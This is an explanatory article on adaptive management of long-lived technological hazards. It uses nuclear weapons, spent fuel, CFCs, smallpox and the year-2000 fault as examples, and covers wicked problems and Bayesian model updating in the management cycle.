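# Adaptive management of long-lived technological hazards

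## What makes a technological hazard long-lived

A technological hazard is something people make, such as a product, process or installation, that can cause harm. Engineers can deal with many such hazards once, for example by redesigning a faulty brake or replacing a leaking valve. Other hazards outlast the people and institutions that created them. Plutonium stays radioactive for longer than any state has existed, no government can withdraw the design of the nuclear bomb, and a city that relies on a dangerous technology cannot quickly stop using it. People have to monitor and manage these long-lived hazards for decades or longer.

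The ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed adaptive management with colleagues in the 1970s, for fisheries and ecosystems whose behaviour nobody could predict well. Managers who use it state what they expect a policy to do, monitor what happens, and revise the policy on a planned cycle. A fisheries agency might set a catch limit that it expects will let the stock recover by a certain amount in five years, count the fish every year, and then raise or cut the limit. A fish stock usually responds within a few seasons and can often recover from a moderate mistake. Managers of reactor waste or a nuclear arsenal cannot count on a quick response or on recovery, so applying the method to technology needs some justification.

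### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

A hazard is a thing or activity that can cause harm. Risk is the chance of that harm combined with its size. A kitchen knife is the same hazard in a locked drawer as on a nursery floor, but the risk is much lower in the drawer. The National Academies' *Understanding Hazards and Risks* gives the example of two districts that suffer equally severe hurricanes, one district once in 200 years and the other every 20 years. Both face the same hazard, but the first faces one-tenth of the risk.

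Those are yearly rates, but a long-lived hazard lasts for many years. If an event has probability *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the once-in-200-years hurricane, this is about 39% over one century and 63% over two. An event that is unlikely during one government's term of office may therefore be more likely than not over the whole period in which the hazard has to be managed.

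There are several ways to put a number on risk. Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018), in *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*, include one that multiplies three terms:

expected damage = P(hazard occurs) × P(exposure, given the hazard) × E(damage, given hazard and exposure)

Here P stands for a probability and E for an average. Aven and colleagues add that none of these figures is the risk itself, and that expected consequences are informative only for large populations and for individual risk. An insurer covering a million cars can plan using the average, but the average is less useful to a government with one nuclear arsenal, because a single event could outweigh everything in the earlier record.

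Official definitions of hazard vary in scope. *Hazard*, an entry in the terminology of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), lists industrial pollution, nuclear radiation, toxic wastes, dam failures and factory explosions among technological hazards, but excludes the risk of armed conflict. This definition covers a warhead that leaks or burns in an accident but not its use in war. Treating nuclear weapons as one subject requires the broader meaning of hazard as a thing or activity that can cause harm.

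Uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about the true value of a quantity or the consequences of an activity. Risk analysts distinguish two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty comes from random variation, as with a fair die, where no amount of study will predict the next throw. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge, which monitoring and research can reduce. For example, a walker may not recognize a mushroom that a botanist could quickly identify.

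Epistemic uncertainty about technological hazards has been large. In the National Academy of Engineering's *Technological and Behavioral Fixes* (1986), the geographer Robert Kates cited a 1984 National Research Council survey that found minimal toxicity information for only a third of drugs and pesticides and a fifth of the chemicals in commerce. The survey relied mostly on public data, so companies may have known more than it showed. The National Academies point out that many of the hazards people now argue about take decades to show their effects, and sometimes harm only the children of those exposed. It can therefore take a generation to learn that a hazard exists.

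### Feedback and reversibility

Feedback occurs when the result of an action changes the conditions that produced it. A thermostat uses feedback to stabilise a room's temperature, cutting the heating when the room warms so that it cools again. When a microphone is too near its loudspeaker, feedback amplifies the sound instead, and the howl gets louder with each pass through the amplifier. Aven and colleagues include such loops in their definition of complexity, since with enough of them nobody can predict a system's behaviour from the behaviour of its parts.

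Much of the feedback around technology comes from how people respond to it. Gilbert White's group at the University of Chicago, where Kates began his career, studied the engineering works that the United States had used since 1936 to control river floods. The works made floods smaller and less frequent, as intended, but the plains then looked safer and attracted building, so there were, as Kates put it, "fewer floods but greater damages". He found a similar pattern in driver training. High-school students who took the courses had somewhat better driving records than other students, but many places lowered the licensing age when they introduced the courses, and accidents among young drivers rose with the number of young drivers. Both measures would have seemed successful if judged only by their direct effects.

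Reversibility is the practical ability to undo a step at acceptable cost. A householder can repaint a wall within days, but someone who fells a two-hundred-year-old oak will not live to see a replacement grow to the same size. The term also applies to harm. The British product safety regulator, OPSS, cites European guidelines that grade an injury partly by how fully the victim can recover. Reversibility is a matter of degree and can change with time. Workers can remove a drum of waste from a warehouse in an afternoon. If the same drum is at the bottom of a backfilled mine, they can still retrieve it in principle, but a later government may refuse to pay for the work.

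### Three reasons a hazard lasts

The most obvious reason a technological hazard lasts is that its material persists. Plutonium-239, which forms in uranium-fuelled reactors and is used as the explosive material in nuclear bombs, has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Half of any quantity decays in that time, so the fraction remaining after *t* years is (1/2)^(*t*/24,000). After a thousand years, 97% remains. If a kilogram had been buried 5,000 years ago, when writing was new, about 865 grams would remain today. The quantity falls to about a thousandth after ten half-lives, or 240,000 years. Burial lowers the risk by keeping the plutonium away from air, water and food, but the plutonium remains hazardous and could reach people if the barriers fail.

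A hazard can also last because the knowledge of how to create it persists. A state may dismantle its warheads, but it keeps the physicists, the drawings and the test results, and since 1945 everyone has known that a nuclear weapon works. Aven and colleagues allow that a hazard may reside in information, although their example, a message that spreads panic, is much shorter-lived than a weapon design. Building a bomb also requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so governments can at least guard the material even if they cannot recall the design.

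Third, a hazard can last because people depend on the technology that creates it. Waterworks have added chlorine to drinking water since the early twentieth century to kill the organisms that cause typhoid. The chlorine also reacts with other substances in the water to produce chloroform and related compounds that can cause cancer. According to the National Academies, experts agree that these compounds kill fewer people than typhoid once did. A city that stopped chlorinating without a replacement would bring back the danger of typhoid, and the alternatives to chlorine have hazards of their own. Morone and Woodhouse (1988) made a related observation in *Averting Catastrophe* about toxic chemicals and nuclear power, both of which pervaded ordinary life by then.

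People tend to become dependent on a technology before they understand its harms. When it is new, its makers can change it easily but have little evidence of harm. By the time the evidence is in, factories, jobs and habits have grown up around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* traces recognition of this tension between knowledge and control to the 1970s, and argues that its severity varies considerably between issues. According to the paper, risk management has gone better where people understand how the harm occurs, where engineers can build precaution into the equipment and officials can build it into their routines, or where the danger comes from research rather than a technology already in use.

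The three reasons a hazard lasts call for different responses. Engineers can contain a persistent material or, in some cases, destroy it. When knowledge of how to build something persists, governments can only control the other things a builder would need. Dependence is in principle the easiest to address, because it can end when someone finds a good substitute, as chemists sometimes do. If a hazard lasts for more than one of these reasons, removing one leaves the others in place.

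### The main cases

Nuclear warheads are a long-lived hazard because their material and the knowledge behind them persist, and because some states depend on them for security. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that nine states held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The total peaked above 70,000 in the mid-1980s and fell by 144 in the latest year, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). Military stockpiles, the warheads available for use, grew by roughly 130 over that year to about 9,745. That year's decline was therefore entirely in retired warheads, and Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) note that those still awaiting dismantlement remain relatively intact.

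Spent fuel is reactor fuel that operators have removed because it no longer sustains the nuclear reaction efficiently. It is intensely radioactive at first and gives off heat, so operators keep it under water for some years. The most intense radiation fades over a few centuries, but the plutonium takes much longer to decay, which makes spent fuel the clearest case of a hazard that lasts because of its material.

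Manufacturers once used ozone-depleting chemicals, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), as refrigerants and spray-can propellants because the chemicals are stable and harmless to breathe in ordinary use. That stability also lets them reach the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and the chlorine destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Some of them stay in the air for about a century. In 1986, the National Academy of Engineering's *Institutions of Hazard Management* still counted ozone depletion among the problems that frustrated governments. The treaty that dealt with it, the Montreal Protocol, followed a year later.

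Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems of their day. Training one is expensive, but the result is a file of numbers, the model's weights, that anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run. The hazard would last mainly through knowledge, as copies and training methods spread, and through dependence, as firms and governments build the models into their daily work. Material persistence plays little part. The size and duration of the danger are much less settled than for plutonium, so frontier AI is better described as a possible long-lived hazard than as an established one.

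### From human need to harm

The study of technological hazards as a class is older than most of this. At Clark University in Massachusetts, Kates worked with the physicist Christoph Hohenemser, Roger and Jeanne Kasperson and others; Clark University's *Technological Hazards*, a bibliography, lists their papers of the early 1980s and the book *Perilous Progress* (1985). They treated a hazard as a chain of causes. Human needs give rise to wants, people choose a technology to satisfy the wants, something sets off a release of material or energy, the release exposes people or other organisms, and the exposure does harm. Each link is a place to intervene. The National Academies later applied the model to garbage from ships, and it fits the CFC refrigerator just as well:

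| Link in the chain | The CFC refrigerator | A way to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Need and want | Fresh food, kept cold at home | Preserve food in other ways |
| Choice of technology | A CFC as the coolant | Use another coolant |
| Initiating event | A worn seal, or a scrapped machine | Maintain the seals |
| Release | The gas escapes | Recover the gas before scrapping |
| Exposure | Thinner ozone, more ultraviolet light on skin | Shade and clothing |
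| Harm | Skin cancer | Early detection and treatment |

Upstream measures, near the top of the table, stop the hazard from arising, while downstream measures limit its effects. The difference is considerable for a material that lasts a century. A new coolant prevents all later releases from the machines that use it, though it does not affect gas already in the air. With shade and clothing, people have to keep protecting themselves for as long as the ozone layer is thin.

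Roger Kasperson and David Pijawka, in work that the National Academies summarise, used the chain to explain why societies handle technological hazards worse than their resources would suggest. The hazards are unfamiliar, societies have little experience of coping with them, and few people see the whole chain. Because there are so many places to intervene, the hazards look more controllable than an earthquake, and people expect a technical correction whatever the social setting. Technological hazards therefore seem "fixable" and get less effort than they need.

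Kates argued that advocates overrate single fixes, which often overlook another link in the chain from cause to consequence or start a new chain. He granted that some simple fixes work. Childproof drug containers substantially reduced deaths among children, though they frustrated old people with arthritis. In commercial aviation, which he considered a well-managed hazard, better aircraft and better crew training act together, with measures at every stage of the chain.

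The long-lived cases partly resemble the hazards that the Clark group had in view. Among the marks of an extremely hazardous technology, Kates lists latency combined with long potency, as in asbestos, and a persistent and ubiquitous capacity to do harm, as in motor vehicles. The first corresponds to persistent material, and the second comes close to dependence. The list also includes biocides, catastrophic potential and damage of global extent, but nothing that corresponds to persistent knowledge. This gap matters for nuclear weapons, because anyone with the design and the material can rejoin a hazard chain that engineers have broken at the stage of manufacture.

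By Kates's account, the group also estimated that coping with technological hazards in 1979 cost the equivalent of 7 to 12% of the gross national product of the United States, about half of it spent on management and the rest suffered as damage. Surprises still occurred, at a rate he put at about two a year worldwide. His examples range from the Bhopal disaster to AIDS and poisoned Tylenol, so the figure is more an impression than a measurement. He cited Holling's work on the dynamics of biological and technological systems among the possible explanations, along with the case of insects that become resistant to pesticides. If a farmer keeps spraying the same product at the same dose, it will work well for some seasons and then become less and less effective.

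## Telling a solvable problem from a condition to be managed

A solvable problem has an end state that people can recognise, after which it needs little or no further effort. A worn brake is one, because a mechanic who replaces it has finished the job. A condition to be managed is a hazard that returns or grows if effort stops, so success means keeping it within limits. Insect resistance is an example, since a farmer whose insects have become resistant to one spray can switch to another, but after some seasons they usually resist that one too. A government that mistakes a lasting condition for a solvable problem will disband the staff too early, and one that makes the opposite mistake may pay for decades of supervision when a single repair would have been enough.

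### Wicked problems

The best-known version of this distinction comes from city planning. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the planner Melvin Webber argued that the methods of science and engineering suit "tame" problems, such as an equation or a chess puzzle, where the solver can tell when the work is finished. They called most problems of social policy "wicked". Gruetzemacher (2018) explains in *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems* that Rittel and Webber thought planners never solve such a problem and at best re-solve it over and over.

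Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems. For example, a wicked problem has no definitive formulation and no stopping rule, its solutions are good or bad rather than true or false, and it can always be a symptom of some other problem. One official may blame street crime on too few police, another on too few jobs and a third on too many guns, and each explanation leads to a different remedy. Because no crime figure can show when the work is complete, planners stop when they run out of money, time or patience.

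Another item on Rittel and Webber's list is awkward for adaptive management, which treats policies as tests. They held that every attempt on a wicked problem is a "one-shot operation", with no opportunity to learn by trial and error, and that the planner has no right to be wrong. A city cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then cheaply remove it, but it can change the speed limit or the toll one month and change it back the next. Whether a step allows a second try depends on whether it can be reversed, not on whether the problem ends. A fishery needs care indefinitely, yet managers can set a new catch limit every year. A bomb-disposal officer's task has a clear end but may allow only one attempt.

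### Problems without a technical solution

Nine years earlier, two weapons scientists, Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, had reached a related conclusion about the arms race in *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* (1964). Wiesner had recently been President Kennedy's science adviser. York had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory and then ran research and engineering at the Pentagon. When they wrote, the nuclear powers that had signed the partial test ban could test only underground. They observed that American military power had grown steadily since the war, while the number of Americans a Soviet attack could kill had risen from millions in the early 1950s to about a hundred million. They judged that this dilemma had "no technical solution", and that the great powers would make it worse if they looked for one in science and technology alone.

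The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who popularized the phrase "technological fix" in the 1960s, took nearly the opposite view from Wiesner and York. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), he credited the hydrogen bomb with solving the problem of war without any change in human nature. Weinberg judged success by whether a great war breaks out, while Wiesner and York judged it by how many people such a war would kill. A larger arsenal could make a great war less likely but more deadly.

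The ecologist Garrett Hardin opened *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) with Wiesner and York's conclusion and extended it well beyond weapons. He defined a technical solution as a change in the techniques of the natural sciences that requires little or no change in people's values or morality. His example of a problem without one was a pasture open to all. Suppose that ten herders share it, and that an extra animal is worth 1 to its owner but does 3 worth of damage to the grazing. The owner gains 1 and bears a tenth of the damage, 0.3, so he adds the animal, and the group loses 2 overall. Every herder can make the same calculation, and better grass only postpones the overgrazing. Rivals in an arms race are in a similar position, since a new missile protects its owner (or seems to) while both sides bear the added danger.

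Hardin's remedy was coercion that the people affected had agreed to. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented villages that had run common pastures and irrigation works for generations under rules they made themselves. Her cases are evidence against Hardin's pessimism, but they fit his definition, because the villagers succeeded through rules and mutual monitoring rather than new techniques. Their work also never ended, since a village that stopped enforcing its grazing rules would soon have had the old problem back.

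In the 1980s, some people still hoped for a technical way out of the arms race. Harper's held a forum in 1985, *Is There A Way Out?*, because both advocates of disarmament and supporters of President Reagan's planned missile defence were attacking nuclear deterrence. The supporters of missile defence claimed that technology could make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete".

### When a technological fix works

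Some technological fixes succeed, and in December 2008 Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University proposed three rules in *Nature* for predicting which ones will. According to Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, the rules are meant to help policy makers decide where to apply such fixes and what to expect of them.

*Three rules for technological fixes*, by Hill, discusses Sarewitz and Nelson's main comparison, between vaccinating children and teaching them to read. Researchers have worked hard on both, with far better results for vaccination. According to the rules, a fix is likely to work if the technology itself largely carries the link between cause and effect. A vaccine does, because it protects a child in much the same way whichever nurse gives it, while a reading method depends on the teacher, the child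 and the home. People must also be able to judge the effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Cases of measles are easy to count, but educators disagree about what good reading is. And research helps most when it improves an existing standardised technical core, which vaccine makers have had since the nineteenth century but reading teachers have not.

Both critics and users of the rules accept that they are loose. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) describe them as a broad heuristic with advantages and disadvantages, and propose using them to screen technologies within a longer process of choice. This modest role is useful for hazards, but a fix may pass the rules and still deal with only one part of a problem. Sarewitz and Nelson thought that machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air would do well by their rules, although the politics of energy plainly does not.

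### Four questions

Together these works suggest four questions to put to any hazard:

- Is there an end state that people would recognise on reaching it?
- Does the hazard return or grow if effort stops?
- Can anyone remove the cause, or only hold back the effects?
- Do the parties agree on what counts as success?

The question about stopping matters most, because its answer determines whether something is a condition to be managed. It is also the hardest to answer by experiment, since relaxing the guard on a nuclear arsenal to see what happens would be too dangerous. The other three questions help predict the answer and can also clarify what a proposed fix is meant to achieve. Engineers who bury radioactive waste, for instance, are trying to end the need for care.

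Smallpox is the standard example of success. The World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign against the disease in 1967, the last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The cause could be removed because the virus lived only in people, nearly every patient had a visible rash, and one vaccination protected for years. Rival governments could agree on an end state of no cases anywhere, and the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign. Health officials could also test whether it was safe to stop. They ended routine vaccination and kept looking for cases, and the disease did not come back.

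The smallpox virus still exists, however. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, caught the disease and died. Laboratories then gave up or destroyed their samples until only two official stocks remained, one in the United States and one in Russia. Governments have argued for decades over whether to keep these for research on drugs and vaccines or destroy them because the virus might escape. Destroying them would no longer remove the risk, because scientists have published the virus's genetic sequence, and in 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had rebuilt the related horsepox virus from DNA it had ordered commercially. Most people born since 1980 have no immunity. The epidemic disease was a solvable problem, but solving it left a smaller, technological condition that someone has to manage.

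The year-2000 software fault is a purer case of a solvable problem. To save memory, early programmers had stored years as two digits, so a program calculating the age in 2000 of someone born in 1965 would compute 00 − 65 and get −65 instead of 35. Programmers knew the cause and the deadline. Those who rewrote the dates with four-digit years ended the problem for good. Many used a cheaper repair that read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This put the fault off until 2020, when some forgotten programs failed. Older systems that count time in seconds from the start of 1970 face a similar limit. They can count only to 2³¹ − 1, which they will reach on 19 January 2038.

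Little went wrong in January 2000. People agreed on the end state but argued over whether the repairs had prevented a disaster or had been largely unnecessary, because countries that had spent much less also had few failures.

| Hazard | Recognisable end state | Returns if effort stops | Removable cause | Agreement on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox as an epidemic | Yes, no cases | No | Yes | Yes |
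| Smallpox virus in laboratories | Doubtful, since scientists can rebuild it | Yes, if security lapses | In part | No |
| Year-2000 fault | Yes, correct dates | Only where programmers postponed it | Yes | Yes, on the repair itself |
| Nuclear weapons | Zero warheads, but zero is hard to prove | Yes | Material in part, knowledge hardly | No |

### Managing or abolishing nuclear weapons

People have argued over the bottom row of the table for more than forty years. In *Living with Nuclear Weapons* (1983), written at the request of Harvard's president, Carnesale, Doty and four colleagues in the Harvard Nuclear Study Group argued for management. They held that nobody can abolish nuclear weapons because the knowledge of how to build them exists. They therefore favoured arms control over disarmament, and concluded that "living with nuclear weapons is our only hope".

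Supporters of this view usually also argue that the temptation to cheat, and the fear that others are cheating, would grow as the number of warheads approached zero. A government that hid ten warheads would gain little while the world still had thousands, but it could dictate to the rest if they had none. Inspectors would also face their hardest task at the end, when they had to show that no warheads remained.

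Jonathan Schell, a writer at *The New Yorker*, made the most influential case on the other side. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), he described the effects of a full-scale nuclear war in detail because he thought people could not act against the danger without facing it. He argued that such a war might extinguish the human species, and that no government has the right to run even a small risk of that. He accepted that the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons was permanent. In *The Abolition* (1984), he tried to use this point against those who favored managing the danger. He argued that if every former nuclear power could rebuild its weapons within weeks, a country that cheated could expect nuclear retaliation. He concluded that the knowledge alone would deter cheating, so nobody would need the warheads.

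The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped create the theory of deterrence, drew the opposite lesson from the same premise. In a 2009 essay he described a disarmed world where a dozen countries would keep plans for rapid rearmament and any serious crisis could start a race to rearm first. The two men disagree about how quickly states could rebuild their weapons and how vulnerable that effort would be to attack. The ability to rebuild deters if rebuilding is slow, visible and hard to disrupt, so that nobody can win by starting early. If a state could gain a decisive lead of a few weeks, or bomb its rival's factories in time, Schell's arrangement would be more dangerous than he hoped. No one has experienced such a world, so the evidence favours neither man.

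Abolitionists also argue from arithmetic. If managers hold the chance of nuclear war at 1% a year, the chance of at least one war is about 63% over a century and more than 99% over five. Management at a constant level of risk therefore fails in the end. If the risk instead starts at 1% and falls by a twentieth of its value every year, the chance of a war ever happening is only about 18%. The figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the true rate, but they show that managers would have to keep reducing the risk rather than just hold it steady. Under abolition, the risk of rearmament would have to keep falling too, because it is not zero.

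Critics saw management mostly as a respectable way to justify keeping the weapons. David Cleary, reviewing *Living with Nuclear Weapons* in the Peace Calendar (1984), called the book an argument for the nuclear status quo with some cosmetic changes. He noted that four of its six authors had served in American administrations, and that they would not endorse even a freeze that both superpowers could verify. He also doubted that the superpowers could manage the danger indefinitely, given the fall of Rome and the British Empire. Cleary was a hostile reviewer, though he credited the group with supporting rough parity over the Reagan administration's "peace through strength". His point about empires is still strong, because permanent management requires institutions that last indefinitely, and none has so far.

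Events since then partly support each side. Warhead numbers have fallen a long way since the 1980s, mostly through the kind of negotiated reduction that managers recommend, but they are still far from zero. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, though none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. The treaty's supporters point out that governments had already outlawed chemical and biological weapons even though people still knew how to make them.

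### Can people forget how to build a bomb?

Both Schell and the Harvard group assumed that the knowledge would last. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) questioned this in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which they acquire by practice, as a child learns to ride a bicycle. Physics textbooks will survive, but if designers retire without training successors, their skill will be lost, and a later generation would have to reinvent the bomb rather than copy it. In *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the article, MacKenzie (1996) estimates that this gap in training would have to last perhaps two generations.

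The founders of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos badly underestimated the work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought that three experienced theorists and a similar number of younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems of designing the bomb. The first plan for the laboratory provided for about forty people. By 1945 it had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of them working on engineering that the physicists had expected to be simple.

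The later history of the bomb supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the American design from the physicist Klaus Fuchs in June 1945 and set out to copy it. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. They acknowledge that producing plutonium in a country devastated by war was a massive effort, so it is unclear how much of the delay was due to missing skill. They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. Designers at Los Alamos and Livermore insisted that computer programs could not replace human judgement, and the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers. Many of those designers were uneasy about a ban on testing, which gave them a reason to stress how much they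 learned from tests.

An experiment at Livermore in the 1960s counts against the thesis. The laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and in less than three years they produced a design that its experts judged credible. They never built it, so the experiment did not test manufacturing skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that later builders would know that the task is feasible and roughly how hard it is, could draw on skills from nuclear power and other military technology, and might settle for a crude weapon that demands less expertise. The loss of skill would make rearmament slower and more expensive, but not impossible.

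Nick Ritchie, a political scientist at the University of York, later extended the argument from designers to whole weapons programmes in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023). He points out that governments have to fund a nuclear arsenal, train recruits, refurbish warheads and keep politicians committed, and that if they stop, the programme deteriorates and becomes steadily harder to rebuild. The hazard from nuclear weapons therefore grows if guards and inspectors stop work, but shrinks if the people who maintain the weapons stop.

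Ritchie describes disarmament as a range of steps, each harder to reverse than the last. In the most easily reversed step, a state takes its warheads apart but keeps the components. A state can go further and give up the means of production, which is roughly what the 2017 treaty requires. Under that treaty, inspectors must verify the irreversible elimination of the weapons programme, and the state must eliminate or convert the related facilities. A state could also close its civil reactors and fuel plants, but existing treaties protect the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Even after closing them, Ritchie concedes, a state determined to rearm whatever the time and cost could probably do so. He therefore prefers "adequate" to "total" irreversibility as the aim.

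Governments could dismantle every nuclear warhead, but on this evidence that would not solve the problem the way eradication solved smallpox. Inspectors would have to watch reactors, enrichment plants and stores of nuclear material for as long as anyone could use them to rearm. Abolition would therefore replace one condition to be managed with another. The new condition might be much safer, because an inspector who missed something would have months to correct the mistake, while a false alarm today may leave only minutes. But if Schelling was right about crises, it might be less stable. The dispute over abolition is about which condition would be less dangerous, and the argument that nuclear weapons cannot be disinvented does not settle it.

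### How useful is the word "wicked"?

Critics of Rittel and Webber make a complaint similar to Cleary's about management. An official who calls homelessness a wicked problem gives people a reason not to expect results. The label is also easy to apply because the ten properties are not an objective test; Gruetzemacher, citing the management scholar John Camillus, treats them as aids to judgement. In a 2019 critique, Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe went further and rejected the sharp distinction between wicked and tame problems.

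The word "wicked" has also become somewhat inflated. Climate policy researchers introduced "super wicked" for problems where time is running out, no central authority exists, the people trying to solve the problem also cause it, and everyone gives too little weight to the future. Gruetzemacher applied this to artificial intelligence and suggested that policy for human-level AI might need a further class, "super, super wicked", though he added that neither the wording nor perhaps the distinction mattered much. A term that can be extended this way gives planners little practical guidance.

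Defenders reply that the idea is more useful as a matter of degree. The Australian policy scholar Brian Head rates problems on their complexity, on uncertainty about risks and remedies, and on how far the parties' values diverge. Different ratings suggest different kinds of work, since research can reduce uncertainty but does little to settle a conflict of values. Head and John Alford have also argued against treating such problems as ones that people must solve completely or not at all. Russell Ackoff, a systems theorist writing in the 1970s, distinguished three successful outcomes. People may solve a problem by finding the best available answer, resolve it by finding one that is good enough, or dissolve it by changing the situation so that the choice no longer matters. Keeping a hazard within limits resolves it in Ackoff's sense, but the limit must be stated so that others can judge the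 managers against it. Without a stated limit, the charge that management is an excuse is hard to answer.

The classification can also be wrong or go out of date, as it did for ozone depletion once governments had agreed on a treaty. Researchers still disagree about whether developers can solve the alignment of AI with human aims once or will have to keep working at it with every new system.

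## How the adaptive management cycle works

A government that accepts a hazard as a condition to be managed still has to decide every year what to do about it, usually without knowing how the hazard will respond. Adaptive management uses these repeated decisions to learn how it responds. *Adaptive Management* (Williams, Szaro and Shapiro 2009), a guide for managers at the US Department of the Interior, divides the method into nine steps. A companion volume with the same title (Williams and Brown 2012) treats the first five as a set-up phase and the rest as a cycle that managers repeat.

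### Setting up

The guide considers hydrilla, an invasive water plant, in a group of southern lakes a suitable problem for adaptive management. Managers want to know how much herbicide to apply and how often. Suppose an agency looks after twelve such lakes. It first brings in people with a stake in the lakes, such as anglers, boaters and lakeside residents. Uncertainty about a policy often appears as disagreement about what its results will be, so the agency needs to hear what each person expects.

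The second step is to agree on a measurable objective, such as having hydrilla cover less than a tenth of each lake's surface within five years. Missing that target can then prompt a change of policy. Williams and colleagues warn that the method does not settle conflicts over objectives. If the anglers want some hydrilla because fish shelter in it, the parties have to negotiate a figure before any testing starts.

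Next, the agency lists the actions it could take. It might spray once a year, spray twice a year, or spray once and inspect boats at the ramps. The actions have to be legal, affordable, and different enough to produce different results.

The fourth step is to build rival models. Each is based on one idea about how the system works and predicts what each action will do. One model might assume that hydrilla regrows from tubers in the mud, so a second spraying each year would exhaust it. Another might assume that boats carry in fragments from elsewhere, so a second spraying would help only briefly and inspecting boats would work better. A model can be a set of equations or a rough sketch, as long as it makes predictions. Managers often object that they have too little data to build one. Williams and colleagues reply that the alternative is to rely on the models in a few people's heads, which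 nobody has written down or tested.

Fifth, the agency designs its monitoring to measure outcomes that the models predict differently. If it sprayed all twelve lakes once a year and measured only the area of weed, both models might fit the results equally well. Counting tubers, or comparing lakes with and without boat inspections, would show which model fits better.

### The inner and outer loops

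The agency then chooses an action, monitors the result, compares it with the predictions and adjusts the next action. If the result differs from the prediction, the model may be wrong. But the crew may also have sprayed badly, the summer may have been unusually warm, or the survey may have missed some weed, so the agency has to check these explanations too. The written prediction distinguishes adaptive management from trial and error, in which a manager may drop a failed policy without learning why it failed.

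These last four steps form an inner loop, which the agency might complete every year. Every few years it should also pause to reconsider the set-up itself, including the objective, the list of actions and the models. Williams and Brown call this outer loop institutional learning, and the two together "double-loop" learning. The agency can learn from the inner loop that boat inspections work better than extra spraying, but it needs the outer loop to learn that it should have been protecting native plants rather than clearing weed.

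Williams and colleagues recommend adaptive management where managers can strongly influence a system but are unsure how it will respond. When they know the response well, they can calculate the best policy, and when they have little influence, they do better to hedge or plan for several scenarios. The results must also arrive in time to affect a later decision. Duck numbers respond to one autumn's hunting by the following spring, but a forest may take decades to respond to a change in felling. The organisation running the programme has to last long enough to use what it learns, and some programmes have failed because the organisation dissolved first.

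### Updating the weights

Managers express their confidence in each model as a weight, which is the probability that the model is the best description of the system among those on the list. The weights add up to 1. When a new result comes in, Bayes' rule gives the new weight of model *i*:

new *w*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ*L*ᵢ ÷ (*w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*L*ₙ)

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of model *i* before the result, *n* is the number of models, and *L*ᵢ is the likelihood, the probability of the observed result if model *i* is true and given the action managers took. The sum on the right keeps the total of the weights at 1. A model gains weight if it gave the result a higher probability than its rivals did on average.

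Suppose two models of a duck population start with equal weight. The first predicts 7 million ducks next spring and the second predicts 8 million, each with a standard error of half a million (roughly how far the count is likely to differ from the prediction by chance). If the survey finds 7.2 million, the weight of the first model rises from 50% to about 77%. If the standard error were a full million, the same count would raise it only to about 57%. Better monitoring speeds up learning, so managers who underestimate the standard error will change their minds too quickly.

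Williams and Brown distinguish four sources of error. The environment varies, managers only partly control the system, they only partly observe it, and they do not fully understand its structure. The weights address the last source, epistemic uncertainty, while the other three make the evidence noisier. Bayes' rule divides the weight only among the models on the list, so if all of them are wrong, the weight on the least bad one may still approach 100%.

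### Putting a value on learning

An action has two kinds of value. It brings a benefit now, and it changes the situation in which managers will make their later decisions. For an action *a*, the total is

*Q*(*a*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ × { *r*ᵢ(*x*, *a*) + *E*ᵢ[*V*(*x*′, *w*′)] }

The symbol Σᵢ means summing the expression over all models, each multiplied by its weight *w*ᵢ. The present state of the system, such as the number of ducks, is *x*, and *r*ᵢ(*x*, *a*) is this period's benefit from action *a* if model *i* is true. The state in the next period is *x*′, and *w*′ is the full set of updated weights. *V* is the best total benefit that managers can expect from then on, and *E*ᵢ is the average over the possible chance outcomes under model *i*. The manager calculates *Q* for every available action and takes the one with the largest *Q*. To find *V*, analysts start at the final period, where there is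 no future to consider, and work backwards.

A separate formula shows how much the managers could gain from knowing the truth. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI), for a single period, is

EVPI = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ × maxₐ *r*ᵢ(*a*) − maxₐ Σᵢ *w*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ(*a*)

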